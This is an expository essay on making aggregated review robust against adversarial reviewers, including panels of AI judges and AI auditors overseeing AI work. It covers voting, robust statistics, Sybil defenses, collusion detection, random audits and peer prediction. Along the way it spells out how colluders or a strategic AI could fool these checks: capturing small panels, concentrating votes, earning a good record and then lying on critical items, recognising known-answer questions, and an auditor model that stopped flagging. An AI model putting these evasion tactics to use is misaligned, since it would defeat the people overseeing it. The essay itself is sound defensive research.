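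A little randomness in honest voters can be useful. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) imagine advisers who each see a private clue and then say "buy" or "sell". Two of the possible clues favor selling, one weakly and one strongly. A perfectly consistent adviser says "sell" after either, so the votes can't be used to tell how strong the clues were. A less consistent adviser says "buy" 27% of the time after the weak clue and less than 1% of the time after the strong one. The number of stray "buy" votes is then evidence of the clues' strength, which raises the best achievable payoff for a group from 0.50 to 0.51 in this example.

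Huang and colleagues prove that when honest, independent experts are noisy enough, majority voting has the best worst-case performance of any rule. This result is a good argument for plain voting among careless people, or among samples from one AI model set to vary its answers. It doesn't cover adversaries, because they assume every expert wants the decision to be correct.

### Capturing a small panel

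An overseer usually can't afford 101 votes on each item and draws a small panel instead. Some panels will then contain more adversaries than the crowd does. Suppose 20% of a large pool is adversarial and honest reviewers never err. A single reviewer drawn at random is adversarial 20% of the time. Adversaries hold at least two seats on

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of three-person panels, and at least five seats on 2.0% of nine-person panels.

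Adversaries need fewer seats on a panel to overturn a verdict when honest reviewers also make mistakes. If honest reviewers are right 90% of the time, panels of three drawn from the same pool give a wrong verdict on 19% of items, and panels of nine on 8%. Without adversaries, panels of nine would be wrong on about 0.1% of items.

If someone can resubmit rejected work to a fresh panel, and each panel has a 10.4% chance of capture, the chance of capturing at least one exceeds 50% after seven tries. With panels of nine, it takes about 36 tries. An overseer who draws panels at random therefore also has to limit resubmission or carry earlier votes forward.

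Requiring more than a simple majority makes it harder for adversaries to force approval but easier for them to block sound work. If approval takes seven votes of nine, adversaries can force it on only 0.03% of panels, but any three adversaries can block it, and 26% of panels contain at least three. This may be a good trade for the hospital's dosing program, since a delay does less harm than poisoning a patient. *GrandDetAuto* (2019), which uses random juries to detect malicious machines in a network, has the same trade-off. Raising the number of jurors who must agree makes a wrong decision much less likely, but when many machines are malicious, more juries fail to reach a decision.

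Those juries are also easier to disrupt than a panel whose votes a trusted overseer counts. The machines must agree by exchanging messages, and the procedure can fail once about a third of the jurors are adversarial, so a jury of nine tolerates only two adversarial jurors. Larger juries are safer, but the number of messages grows with the square of the jury's size.

### Concentrating votes on one item

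The calculations so far assume that platforms assign reviewers at random. Many platforms let reviewers choose what to review, and then the adversarial share of the whole crowd is a poor predictor of any particular verdict. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviewers work together, and a typical item attracts nine honest votes. If all 100 review the same item, they cast 92% of its votes although they make up 1% of the crowd. If the platform instead drew nine reviewers at random, the chance that at least five belonged to the group would be less than one in ten million.

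Random assignment lowers p because it sends work to people who may not understand it. Drawing at random from qualified reviewers avoids that but makes the pool smaller. Twenty adversaries are 2% of a pool of 1,000, but if all of them register as kidney specialists and only 30 honest specialists exist, they are 40% of the pool that reviews kidney doses.

An attacker needs few votes to sway the result for an item that few honest reviewers have scored. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Sparse Voting* that when there are far more items than honest voters can score, some items will have no honest score. One malicious vote then decides the result, and using the median instead of the mean doesn't help, because the median of a single score is that score.

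Their remedy is to limit what any voter can do to any item. Given scores s₁, s₂ and so on, their rule chooses the value z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + |z − s₁| + |z − s₂| + …

Each vote pulls z toward itself with the same force, however extreme the vote is. The first term pulls z back toward a default of zero, with a force that grows as z moves away. A lone voter can therefore move the result by at most L, and F voters acting together can move it by at most F × L. With L = 0.1, ten attackers can shift a score by at most one point.

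The limit also applies to honest voters. Even if everyone who scores an item gives it a 4, the result doesn't reach 4 until 40 people have scored it. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and conjecture that no rule that limits each voter's influence can always recover the view of a majority of active voters.

The full method also corrects for differences in how people use the scale, and Allouah and colleagues tested it on simulated voters. Honest voters scored about 8% of the 300 items, while malicious voters scored every item and all gave the same random scores. If 10% of voters are malicious, they cast 58% of the votes on an average item. The results withstood these voters better with L set to 0.1 than with no limit, and were only slightly less accurate when there were no malicious voters. But when honest voters scored the fewest items, a simpler method without the cross-voter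 correction did better, because too few voters had scored the same items for the correction to work.

### Fake accounts

Random assignment and a limit per voter are not enough if one person can open many accounts. Against 1,000 honest reviewers who are right 75% of the time, an attacker needs about 500 accounts to reach the threshold for overturning a large vote. Getting that many is hard if the attacker has to bribe a different person for each account, but easy if opening one takes a minute.

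*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the defenses of Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. Users start with full trust if their email address is hard to obtain in bulk, such as one at the World Health Organization rather than one from the free provider Proton Mail.

Everyone else needs someone to vouch for them. A user who vouches for m people gives each of them 0.8/(m + 5) of the user's own trust. A fully trusted user who vouches for one friend gives that friend 0.13, and one who vouches for 100 fake accounts gives them a total of 0.76. The fake accounts can vouch for further accounts, but Hoang and colleagues prove that the total trust flowing from one user's vouches is at most four times that user's own trust.

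Tournesol's users wanted newcomers to have some say, so accounts without trust also get votes. For each video, the system caps the total extra voting power of insufficiently trusted users at 2, plus one tenth of the total trust of everyone who rated the video. If 30 fully trusted users rated it, fake accounts share at most 5 votes, or 14% of the total, no matter how many there are. If only one trusted user rated it, the fake accounts can share 2.1 votes against 1, or about two-thirds of the total.

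The cap on voting power therefore works well on popular videos and poorly on obscure ones. As a second safeguard, Tournesol combines scores using a rule related to Allouah and colleagues', again with L = 0.1, so at this last step 2.1 votes can shift a video's score by at most about 21 points on a public scale from −100 to 100.

Tournesol has used the system since September 2023. By the time of the paper, more than 10,000 users had made over 190,000 comparisons among more than 35,000 videos. Even with that much use, coverage was thin. Each comparison involves two videos, so the average video had appeared in about eleven comparisons, and many must have appeared in fewer because users choose what to compare.

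Hoang and colleagues report no measurements of real attacks, but they simulated untrustworthy users who scored everything the opposite way from the rest. With tight limits on influence, the final scores stayed positively correlated with the truth, apparently even when most users were untrustworthy (the text says "trustworthy" here, which looks like a mistake for "untrustworthy"). When most users were trustworthy, looser limits gave more accurate scores. The simulation assumed that every user who started with full trust deserved it, so we can learn little from it about attackers who gain access to a trusted email account.

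### Scores instead of votes

Reviewers often give a score, which lets an adversary choose how far to push as well as in which direction. Statisticians compare ways of combining scores by their breakdown point, the smallest share of scores an adversary must corrupt to be able to push the result arbitrarily far from the truth.

Suppose five reviewers score the safety of the hospital's dosing program from 0 to 5. The program is dangerous, and if all five were honest, they would give it 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. The attacker takes over reviewers starting with the harshest and has each one enter a 5. In the last column, a single corrupt reviewer enters 500 and the software fails to reject it.

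| Rule | Breakdown point | No adversaries | One | Two | Three | One enters 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 of 5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.68 | 101.2 |
| Trimmed mean (drop the highest and lowest score) | 2 of 5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.93 | 1.6 |
| Median | 3 of 5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

As the number of reviewers grows, the mean's breakdown point falls toward zero, since one extreme score is always enough to distort the mean. The median's breakdown point approaches one half. The number of scores a trimmed mean drops at each end determines its breakdown point, so whoever uses it has to guess the number of adversaries in advance.

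An attacker can change a decision with fewer than half the reviewers even when the breakdown point is one half. If the hospital accepts any program that scores at least 1.7, two corrupt reviewers out of five are enough under the median, because they move it from 1.4 to 1.8. Yes/no votes are the extreme case. The median of a set of zeros and ones is the majority verdict, which has a breakdown point of one half, but 17% of a large crowd can reverse it when honest reviewers are right 60% of the time. The breakdown point measures how much corruption makes a result meaningless, but less corruption can make it wrong, depending on how widely the honest answers are spread and how close they are to the decision threshold.

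Guo and Kong give the trimmed mean its strongest justification. They measure a rule by its regret, the difference between its expected error and that of an ideal judge who sees only the honest reports and knows how those relate to the truth. Experts in their model answer yes or no, and the rule has to produce a probability. Below the limit on the adversarial share described earlier, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret sets aside k votes on each side, where k is the number of adversaries, and reports the share of "yes" among the rest. (This is for error measured as plain distance from the truth. For squared error, the best rule has a similar shape but gives more cautious probabilities.)

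For evenly balanced questions and experts who are right 90% of the time, the worst-case regret is 0.10 without adversaries, 0.13 when a fifth of the experts are adversarial and 0.30 when two-fifths are. These numbers do not depend on how many experts there are, because in the worst case the honest experts' errors are correlated.

### A panel of AI judges under attack

AI judges often score several qualities at once, such as correctness and clarity. Taking the median of each quality separately can give odd results. If there are three qualities and each of three judges gives a 5 on a different one and a 0 on the other two, the medians are all 0. Yet every judge thought the work excellent in some respect. The geometric median avoids this by treating each judge's scores as a point in space and finding the location with the smallest total distance to all the points, which here is 1.67 on each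 quality. With only one quality, it is the ordinary median.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, propose the geometric median for panels of AI judges, which commonly use the mean. In their model, judge i gives a corrupted score with probability αᵢ and is otherwise right on average. If the corrupted scores average μᵢ and the true score is y, the mean of N judges is off by

(1/N) × [α₁(μ₁ − y) + α₂(μ₂ − y) + … + α_N(μ_N − y)].

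They conclude that the mean has "unbounded bias" whenever any judge is sometimes corrupted, however large the panel. The proof moves one judge's corrupted score further from the truth as the panel grows, which requires scores outside the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, one of N judges can move the mean by at most 5/N, or about half a point on a panel of nine. Rejecting scores outside the scale therefore bounds the bias without replacing the mean. But if a fifth of all scores are corrupt, the remaining bias can still reach a full point, and adding judges with the same failure rate doesn't reduce it.

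The guarantee for the geometric median is more informative. Suppose a share 1 − α of the judges' points lie within a distance r of the truth, with α below one half. Then the geometric median lies within

r × (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of the truth, whatever the other judges do. The factor multiplying r is 1.03 when 20% of the points are corrupt, 1.34 at 40% and 3.6 at 49%. But r measures how close the honest judges are to the truth, and if they share a mistake it is large to begin with.

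Acharya and colleagues tested the rule using 13 openly available models as judges, mostly in panels of three. The models ranged from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters and scored AI responses from three collections that came with reference scores. They then corrupted up to 50% of the individual scores at random, in four ways, and measured the typical error (root-mean-square error).

The geometric median improved most on the mean when corrupted scores were far off the scale. On a collection scored from 0 to 4, with 40% of scores corrupted, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's about 9.2. An error of 9.2 is still useless, since no guess within the scale could be that far off, and a simple range check would have worked better than either rule. At this corruption rate, at least two of the three judges are corrupt on 35% of items, which puts those items past the breakdown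 point.

A more realistic test corrupted answers by setting the score for each quality to the top or bottom of the scale at random. With 30% of answers corrupted, a panel of three small models had an error of 1.18 using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the mean. Mistral-Large-3, a single model with 18 times as many parameters as the three combined, had an error of 1.55 with its answers corrupted at the same rate. Taking a separate median for each quality did as well as the geometric median on every kind of corruption except this one.

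On the remaining two kinds, all-zero scores and inverted scores, the geometric median and the mean were nearly tied. They differed by up to 0.3 in either direction, which Acharya and colleagues call negligible, although the gain in the previous test was only 0.27. Inverted scores are the closest of the four kinds to what a deliberate saboteur would enter, so the tests provide little evidence that the geometric median would protect much against that kind of attack.

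The geometric median guards against corrupted scores and adds little error when there are none. Without corruption, it increased the error by at most 6.4%, and typically by about 1%. When the researchers replaced corrupted scores with the true score plus unbiased noise, the mean did slightly better, as expected from theory. Real judges do sometimes fail badly. The software recorded zeros for malformed answers, which made up 0.6% of answers on one collection, 3.4% on another, and 33% of the smallest model's answers to some multilingual items. Treating these answers as missing would be simpler than relying on other judges to outvote them.

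In all these tests, the corrupt scores were chosen at random, whereas an attacker would put the corrupt judges on the same item and have them agree. Against such an attack, a robust rule can do worse than the mean. If two judges give a 5 to work that deserves a 1, and a third gives it a 1, the mean is 3.67, which is below a pass mark of 4, but the geometric median is 5, so the work passes.

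## Identifying reliable reviewers from agreement and spot checks

An overseer who collects many verdicts from the same reviewers can estimate which reviewers are reliable and give their verdicts more weight. The overseer bases this estimate on how often reviewers agree with one another and on trusted checks, in which the overseer, or someone the overseer trusts, judges a small sample of items.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

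In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classical method for using agreement. It assumes that reviewers err independently and, in its simplest version, that each reviewer's accuracy is the same on every item.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each judge whether 100 modules of the hospital's dosing program are correct, and nobody has an answer key. All three agree on 45 modules. Ben disagrees with the other two on 21, Carl on another 21, and Ana on 13.

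1. Guess the answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each reviewer's accuracy against those guesses. Ana matches the majority on 87 modules, and Ben and Carl match it on 79 each.
3. Reweight the votes. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a vote from a reviewer with accuracy p multiplies the odds of that answer by p/(1 − p). Ana's vote is worth a factor of 6.7, and Ben's and Carl's are worth 3.8 each, or 14.2 together. On the 13 modules where Ana stands alone, Ben and Carl still prevail, but their answer is now only 68% likely.
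4. Repeat, using these probabilities in place of the first guesses. Ben and Carl get only partial credit for the 13 modules, so their estimated accuracy falls to 74%, which lowers their weight in the next round.

After many rounds, the estimates settle at 90% for Ana and 70% for each of the others. Ana's vote then shifts the odds by a factor of 9, while Ben's and Carl's together shift them by a factor of 5.4, so the verdict on the 13 modules changes.

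| Who disagrees with the other two | Modules | First guess | Final verdict | Probability that the final verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | Shared answer | Shared answer | 98% |
| Ben | 21 | Ana and Carl's | Ana and Carl's | 90% |
| Carl | 21 | Ana and Ben's | Ana and Ben's | 90% |
| Ana | 13 | Ben and Carl's | Ana's | 62% |

If the estimates are correct, majority voting is right on 87% of modules and the reweighted verdict on 90%. This modest gain requires no trusted checks.

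A fuller version estimates how often each reviewer gives each wrong answer in place of each correct one. With L possible answers, that takes L(L − 1) rates per reviewer (*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, 2014), so a five-point scale needs 20. This helps with a reviewer who approves everything, because the estimated rates can show that this person's approval carries no information. On small datasets, however, it often fits noise rather than a real pattern.

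*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the method can accurately estimate both the answers and the workers' abilities when its assumptions hold. Those assumptions will fail in a crowd with adversaries. According to the paper, the method loses accuracy when they fail, while majority voting is robust to such failures.

### When a group agrees with itself

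Suppose nine reviewers judge a long list of items. Six are honest, make mistakes independently, and are each right 70% of the time. The other three copy a shared answer sheet that one of them filled in by tossing a coin, so their answers always match but carry no information about the items.

Majority voting is right 70% of the time. But the three dishonest reviewers often decide the majority because they vote as a block, so they match it on 78% of items, while each honest reviewer matches it on only 66%. Weighting reviewers by these match rates gives the three so much influence that only a unanimous vote of the six honest reviewers can overrule them. If the method treats each round's verdicts as correct when it sets the next weights, the three match the reweighted verdicts on 94% of items. From then on they decide every item, and the final verdicts are right half the time.

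Three AI models that honestly share a misconception would gain influence in the same way.

The votes do contain a clue that something is wrong. If the three were always right, they would agree with a 70%-accurate reviewer on 70% of items, but they agree on only 50%. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses patterns of this kind, in the correlations between reviewers' answers, to identify large numbers of cooperating adversaries. The algorithm in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) recovers workers' error rates, given enough data, even when almost half the workers collude perfectly and make errors that depend on the task. That is much better than voting on one item at a time, where 17% of a large crowd can be enough to overturn a verdict.

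### When a good record hides a few lies

A reviewer who is right on 95% of items can still be wrong on every item that matters. Suppose an attacker reviews 1,000 modules and lies only about the 50 that control lethal doses. The attacker's accuracy is 95%, so their vote multiplies the odds by 19. Three honest reviewers who are each right 70% of the time together multiply the odds by only 12.7. The attacker's good record therefore lets them outvote all three on the modules where lying does harm.

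Recommendation systems have long faced this attack. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) describes an effective scheme in which a manipulator creates many accounts that all praise the product being promoted and otherwise rate exactly as honest users do. An attacker who can also submit work can build a record of sound judgment even more easily, by submitting obviously bad items and having their own accounts reject them.

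Updating the weights after every item doesn't solve the problem. Under the multiplicative weights rule, a standard method in machine learning, a forecaster reduces an expert's weight after each error. An honest expert who errs on one item in five therefore loses weight faster than a saboteur who lies on one in ten. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, study a forecaster with two experts, one of them malicious. They prove that the malicious expert can impose extra losses on the forecaster by deciding in each round whether to tell the truth, based on everything that has happened so far. An adaptive version of the rule limits the damage about as well as any rule can in the long run, but doesn't eliminate it.

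The overseer can keep separate records for different kinds of work, so that a reviewer who judges screen layouts well isn't trusted on lethal doses for that reason. This helps only if each category has enough items to show a pattern in a reviewer's judgments, and the most important categories often have the fewest items.

### Why agreement alone cannot settle it

An example helps explain Kleindessner and Awasthi's limit of almost half. Suppose 40 of 100 reviewers are honest, err independently and are each right 90% of the time. Another 40 agree on a false answer sheet, and each copies it with random mistakes on 10% of items. The last 20 answer by coin toss.

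The table of votes now contains two groups of 40 with the same internal agreement and the same rate of apparent mistakes. If the false sheet were true and the true one false, the table would be statistically identical. A rule that uses only the votes and picks the honest group in one case must therefore pick the dishonest group in the other. More votes or computing power would not help, because the table doesn't contain the information needed to tell which group is honest.

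The false sheet can match the truth on 95% of items and differ on the rest, in which case the two groups will mostly agree. When honest reviewers are more than half of the crowd, no rival group can be as large, so the overseer can identify the honest group by its size. When honest reviewers are less than half, the overseer needs outside information, such as their own judgment of an item on which the groups differ.

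### Choosing among clusters with trusted checks

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, work out how much outside information an overseer needs to pick out the best items in a large collection rated by a large crowd. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1. A share α of the reviewers is reliable, and α can be well under half.

Reliable reviewers must make independent errors and roughly agree with the overseer about which items are better. They may be harsher or more lenient than the overseer, as long as a substantial difference in quality produces a difference in their expected ratings. The remaining reviewers can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The system assigns items at random, and the overseer rates a sample only after everyone else has finished, so adversaries can't adjust their ratings to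 that sample.

Reliable reviewers agree on the ranking, so they form one cluster containing at least a fraction α of the crowd. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, or four if α is a quarter. The overseer can rate a few random items themselves and keep the large cluster whose ratings match theirs best.

Two reviewers from a large crowd will almost never have rated the same item, so their ratings usually can't be compared directly. Steinhardt and colleagues instead estimate a complete table, with a row for each reviewer and a column for each item, that marks which items each reviewer would place in the top share β. They choose the table that best fits the actual ratings while keeping its nuclear norm small. The nuclear norm is a quantity that tends to be small when a table consists of a few repeated patterns. Reliable reviewers should have nearly the same row, so their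 ratings help fill in one another's gaps.

Each row may mark only the permitted share of items. Without this limit, a spammer who praised half of all items would gain more influence than an honest reviewer who praised the best tenth. The algorithm then uses the overseer's ratings to find the share α of rows whose marked items look best, averages those rows, and turns the average into a definite list.

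When there are as many reviewers as items, the main theorem guarantees that, with 99% probability, the chosen items are on average at most ε worse than the true top share β. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this requires

1/(βε²) trusted ratings, and 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each reviewer.

Neither number grows with the size of the collection. An overseer could in principle curate a billion items with the same number of trusted ratings needed for a million items, even if most of the crowd is adversarial.

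Suppose half the reviewers are reliable (α = 0.5) and the overseer wants the best tenth (β = 0.1) with an average loss of at most 0.1 (ε = 0.1). The overseer then needs about 1,000 trusted ratings, which a small team could supply, but each reviewer needs to rate about 800,000 items. At 25 ratings an hour, the rate Google DeepMind's raters managed, this would take each reviewer 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.

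Noisier reviewers increase the number of ratings needed. The 800,000 figure assumes that reliable reviewers' average ratings equal the overseer's. If each item is either good or bad and a reliable reviewer agrees with the overseer 60% of the time, the bound on the loss is three times as large. Restoring the original bound would then require about 9,000 trusted ratings and 65 million ratings per reviewer.

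The proof requires these figures, but the method may work with far fewer ratings. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the number of trusted ratings is close to the minimum, at least when α is no larger than β, but they doubt that the number of ratings per reviewer is. They suggest that a better analysis might reduce the number per reviewer to about log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²), which is below 1,000 in this example. So the theorem is good evidence that a minority of honest reviewers can be enough, but it is not yet a practical design.

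The guarantee also limits only the average loss per item. If the overseer selects 100,000 items, an average loss of 0.1 allows 10,000 worthless items in place of perfect ones. An attacker who wants one particular item approved can therefore succeed even when the guarantee holds.

### Making each trusted check count

Much of the effort goes into finding the clusters. Once an overseer has a short list of candidate answer sheets, choosing among them takes few checks. Each check on an item that divides the candidates evenly eliminates half of them, so the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) notes. In the earlier example of two groups of 40, one check on a disputed item would be enough if it weren't for the 10% noise.

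An overseer can also save checks for the items that need them. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) presents an algorithm that accepts the crowd's answer when the majority is large enough and asks for a trusted label otherwise. Suppose 40% of workers are reliable and make no mistakes. If more than 90% of the crowd gives the same answer, that answer must be right, because the reliable 40% can't all be in the other 10%. When the crowd is more divided, the algorithm gets a trusted label and starts again with only the workers whose answer matched it. Each restart raises the reliable share, from 40% to at least 42% the first time. Nine restarts are enough to bring it above 70%, after which the algorithm relies on the majority.

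*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows that the honest minority can be tiny if there are enough reviewers. Suppose each reviewer rates r random items as good or bad, and honest reviewers make no mistakes. Any set of r items has 2ʳ possible patterns of ratings. If the honest share of reviewers exceeds 1/2ʳ, the true pattern always makes up more than 1/2ʳ of the responses for that set. Some other pattern must then make up less than 1/2ʳ, and the overseer can rule it out. Doing this for every set of r items leaves only a few substantially different ways to rate all the items, and the overseer can choose among them with a fixed number of trusted checks.

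With ten ratings per reviewer, it is enough for just over one reviewer in 1,024 to be honest, or about one in 357 if honest reviewers are wrong 10% of the time. But the number of reviewers has to grow roughly as nʳ, where n is the number of items and r is the number of ratings per reviewer. Ignoring constants, 1,000 items with ten ratings per reviewer would require about 10³⁰ reviewers, far more people than have ever lived. With two ratings each, about a million reviewers would be enough, but more than a quarter of them would have to be honest.

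### Known-answer questions and random audits

Platforms that pay people to label data often use a much simpler check. They mix in questions whose answers they already know, called gold sets, and drop or downweight workers who do badly on them. X similarly uses past ratings to filter the people who rate its notes.

A few questions with known answers are enough to catch careless workers. If the platform requires 16 correct answers out of 20 yes/no questions, someone who guesses at random passes 0.6% of the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time passes 96% of the time. Strategic workers are harder to catch. If they can recognize these questions, perhaps because colleagues share a list, they can answer them carefully and answer the rest however they like.

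Steinhardt and colleagues point out that gold sets also make little sense for open-ended work, such as translating a paragraph, where many answers are equally good. Their method therefore has the overseer judge items after the crowd has rated them.

Random audits work the same way. The overseer chooses which items to check only after the reviews are in, so reviewers can't know which answers will be checked. If the overseer audits each item with probability ρ, a reviewer who lies on s items is caught with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)ˢ. With 5% of items audited, a reviewer who lies on 50 items has a 92% chance of being caught, but one who lies on a single item has only a 5% chance. Where a single lie can kill a patient, the overseer should audit critical items at a much higher rate, or check all of them.

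*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining random audits with an AI reviewer. One AI system, the solver, submits an answer or declines to. A second, the auditor, flags answers it considers wrong. Every flagged answer goes to a judge, which might be a human or a debate, and each unflagged answer goes to the judge with probability ρ. This random choice is made after the answer and the auditor's decision are final, and neither AI system sees it.

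When the judge rejects an answer that the auditor let through, training can penalize both the solver and the auditor, so an auditor can't protect faulty work or save effort by staying silent. The overseer must not record unjudged answers as correct. To estimate the overall error rate, the overseer must count each randomly reviewed answer 1/ρ times. If the judge reviews 45 of 900 unflagged answers (an audit rate ρ of 5%) and finds three errors, the estimate is 60 errors among the 900. A fourth error would raise the estimate to 80, so a low audit rate saves work but gives imprecise estimates.

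Being caught occasionally may not be enough to discourage a solver. Let G be what it gains from a persuasive wrong answer, and D the reward it loses when the judge rejects one. Wrong and right answers reach the judge with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and the judge rejects them with probabilities t and f. Leaving aside accidental errors by the solver, misleading answers don't pay when

D × (q₁t − q₂f) > G.

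Suppose the judge rejects 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and ρ is 5%. If the auditor never flags anything, D must be 25 times G. If the auditor flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, D must be only 1.4 times G. Random audits set a minimum level of scrutiny, but a competent auditor provides most of the deterrence. An auditor that flags right answers more often than wrong ones can make honesty the worse strategy.

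In Agarwal and colleagues' basic model, where the auditor alone decides when to call the judge, a larger penalty pushes the solver to behave better, which leaves less for the auditor to find. At equilibrium, doubling the penalty halves the rate of auditing but doesn't change how often the solver behaves well.

The auditor's incentive to flag collapsed in an experiment with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. Under one fixed set of rewards, correct programs became more common, and at a checkpoint midway through training the auditor declined to flag 99.7% of the time. Adjusting the rewards during training reduced the share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program from 62% to 29%, compared with about 60% under fixed rewards. Part of the drop came from the solver learning to decline tasks it would probably fail.

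Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers judged programs by running tests. The version with random review and a fallible judge remains a proposal. The researchers also mention using several auditors and calling the judge when enough of them object, but warn that auditors may then leave the work to one another or copy one another's false alarms.

### Reputation that resists manipulation

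Trusted checks can also come from the reviewers' own experience, because someone who follows a recommendation often finds out whether it was good. While a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, Paul Christiano studied how honest users can pool such experiences when many other users lie about theirs.

Unlike Steinhardt and colleagues, Christiano aims to protect honest users from bad decisions rather than to produce one correct list for everyone. His doctoral thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), brings this work together. It defines an algorithm as manipulation-resistant if honest users do nearly as well as if they had all followed the single best strategy in hindsight. The shortfall is called regret. The guarantee holds for every group of users at once, so the system never has to decide who is honest, and users with unusual tastes get the same protection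 as those surrounded by liars.

In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) considers users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with a merchant or with one another. Each additional dishonest user reduces the honest users' combined payoff by at most about k^(2/3) times the largest possible payoff, where k is the average number of decisions per user. No system can guarantee a loss below about k^(1/2) times that payoff, because honest users must have some bad experiences before they can identify the dishonest ones. With 100 decisions per user, and ignoring constants, each dishonest user causes a loss of at most about 22 times the largest possible payoff, and a loss of at least 10 times is unavoidable in the worst case. A 2016 paper with the same title extends the approach to merchants whose quality changes over time, and its guarantee holds even when a large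 majority of users is malicious.

*Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (2016) describes one such system, which maintains a set of decision rules, such as "trust merchants with a long history", and gives more weight to rules that perform well. Liars can lower a good rule's weight by reporting bad results for it. Christiano's solution is for the system to learn which users each rule should be applied to. If a user keeps reporting that a rule performs badly, the system stops applying the rule to that user, and the user's reports then stop lowering the rule's weight.

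When honest users are a small share α of a large community, each honest user's regret over k decisions is about √(k log(1/α)), because each still has to learn which of roughly 1/α groups to trust. A user learning alone from M rules would have a regret of about √(k log M). With 1,000 rules and a tenth of users honest, sharing reduces regret by about 40%, again ignoring constants. This gain is useful, but much smaller than honest users would get if they knew one another.

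Knowing who is connected to whom can greatly reduce the harm from manipulative users. In Christiano's thesis, the bound on additional regret per user is roughly √(ka), where a is the manipulative share of all users. When the social network is known, a becomes the share of honest users' connections that lead to manipulators. If half of all accounts are manipulative but only 1% of honest users' friends are, the bound falls by a factor of about seven. Tournesol's vouching system depends on a similar assumption, that honest people rarely vouch for fake accounts.

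For reviewing AI work, the harder requirement to meet is that honest users can tell afterwards whether the work turned out well. A buyer knows whether a parcel arrived, but a doctor who uses the hospital's new dosing program may not know whether the dose or the illness caused a patient's decline. A backdoor in the code might also do nothing for years.

### Checks that nobody can perform

Trusted checks can show which group of reviewers is honest only if someone is able to make them. For short factual claims, the main obstacle is cost. For the dosing program, the hospital needs a pharmacist, an engineer and a statistician to work together. If they take a week per item, the 1,000 trusted ratings in the earlier example would take about 19 years.

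If the hospital checks only the easy items, it can't assume that reviewers who do well on those will do well on the rest. Honest reviewers may do worse on hard items because they are easier to fool there, and adversaries have an incentive to be accurate where checking is easy and lie where it is hard. The hospital also can't wait for the truth to emerge, as people can with forecasts and some software bugs, because it would learn which doses were lethal only after patients had died.

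An overseer who checks items they don't understand can do harm. Steinhardt and colleagues define reliable reviewers as those who agree with the overseer, and their procedure looks for the cluster of reviewers who agree most. If a false but convincing argument persuades the overseer, the procedure will favor reviewers who were also persuaded, or pretended to be, and set aside those who noticed the error.

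## Rewarding truthful reviews when answers cannot be checked

When nobody can check the answers, an overseer can still try to set payments so that reviewers earn the most by being honest. The obvious method, paying reviewers for agreeing with the majority, rewards dishonesty when a reviewer expects the majority to be wrong. Suppose a reviewer knows the current dose limit for patients with weak kidneys and sees an 80% chance that most colleagues will apply the outdated limit and approve the program. If the hospital pays $10 for a vote that matches the majority, approving the program earns the reviewer $8 on average, while honestly rejecting it earns $2.

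Paying two reviewers to agree can fail even when they share no misconception. Suppose a fifth of the program's modules are faulty. Each reviewer notices the fault in 60% of the faulty modules and wrongly sees one in 10% of the sound modules, and the reviewers err independently. If Dora and Emil review the same 100 modules, then on average both see a fault in 8, each sees one alone in 12, and neither sees one in 68.

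When Dora sees a fault, it has a 60% chance of being real. But Emil sees a fault in only 8 of the 20 modules where Dora sees one. If she earns $10 when her answer matches his, reporting the fault earns her $4 on average and approving the module earns her $6, so she does better by approving a module that she believes is probably faulty.

### Peer prediction

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better scheme, called peer prediction, in 2005. It pays reviewers for how well their reports predict someone else's. In the example, the hospital's software turns Dora's report into a forecast of Emil's. If she reports a fault, it forecasts a 40% chance that Emil will report one too (8 in 20). If she reports no fault, it forecasts 15% (12 in 80). Dora then earns

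$10 × [1 − (forecast − outcome)²],

where the outcome is 1 if Emil reports a fault and 0 if he doesn't. Payment rules of this kind are called proper scoring rules, because a person's expected pay is highest when the forecast equals what they really believe. Dora therefore wants the software to use the forecast that fits what she saw.

| Situation | Dora's average pay if she reports a fault | If she reports no fault |
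|---|---|---|
| She saw a fault, and Emil is honest | $7.60 | $6.98 |
| She saw no fault, and Emil is honest | $8.10 | $8.73 |
| Emil always reports no fault | $8.40 | $9.78 |

Dora and Emil each earn more by telling the truth as long as the other is honest. Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Reporting "no fault" every time without reading the code is also an equilibrium, and it pays each of them $9.78 per module, compared with an average of $8.50 for honest work. Always reporting a fault is a third equilibrium, but it pays only $6.40.

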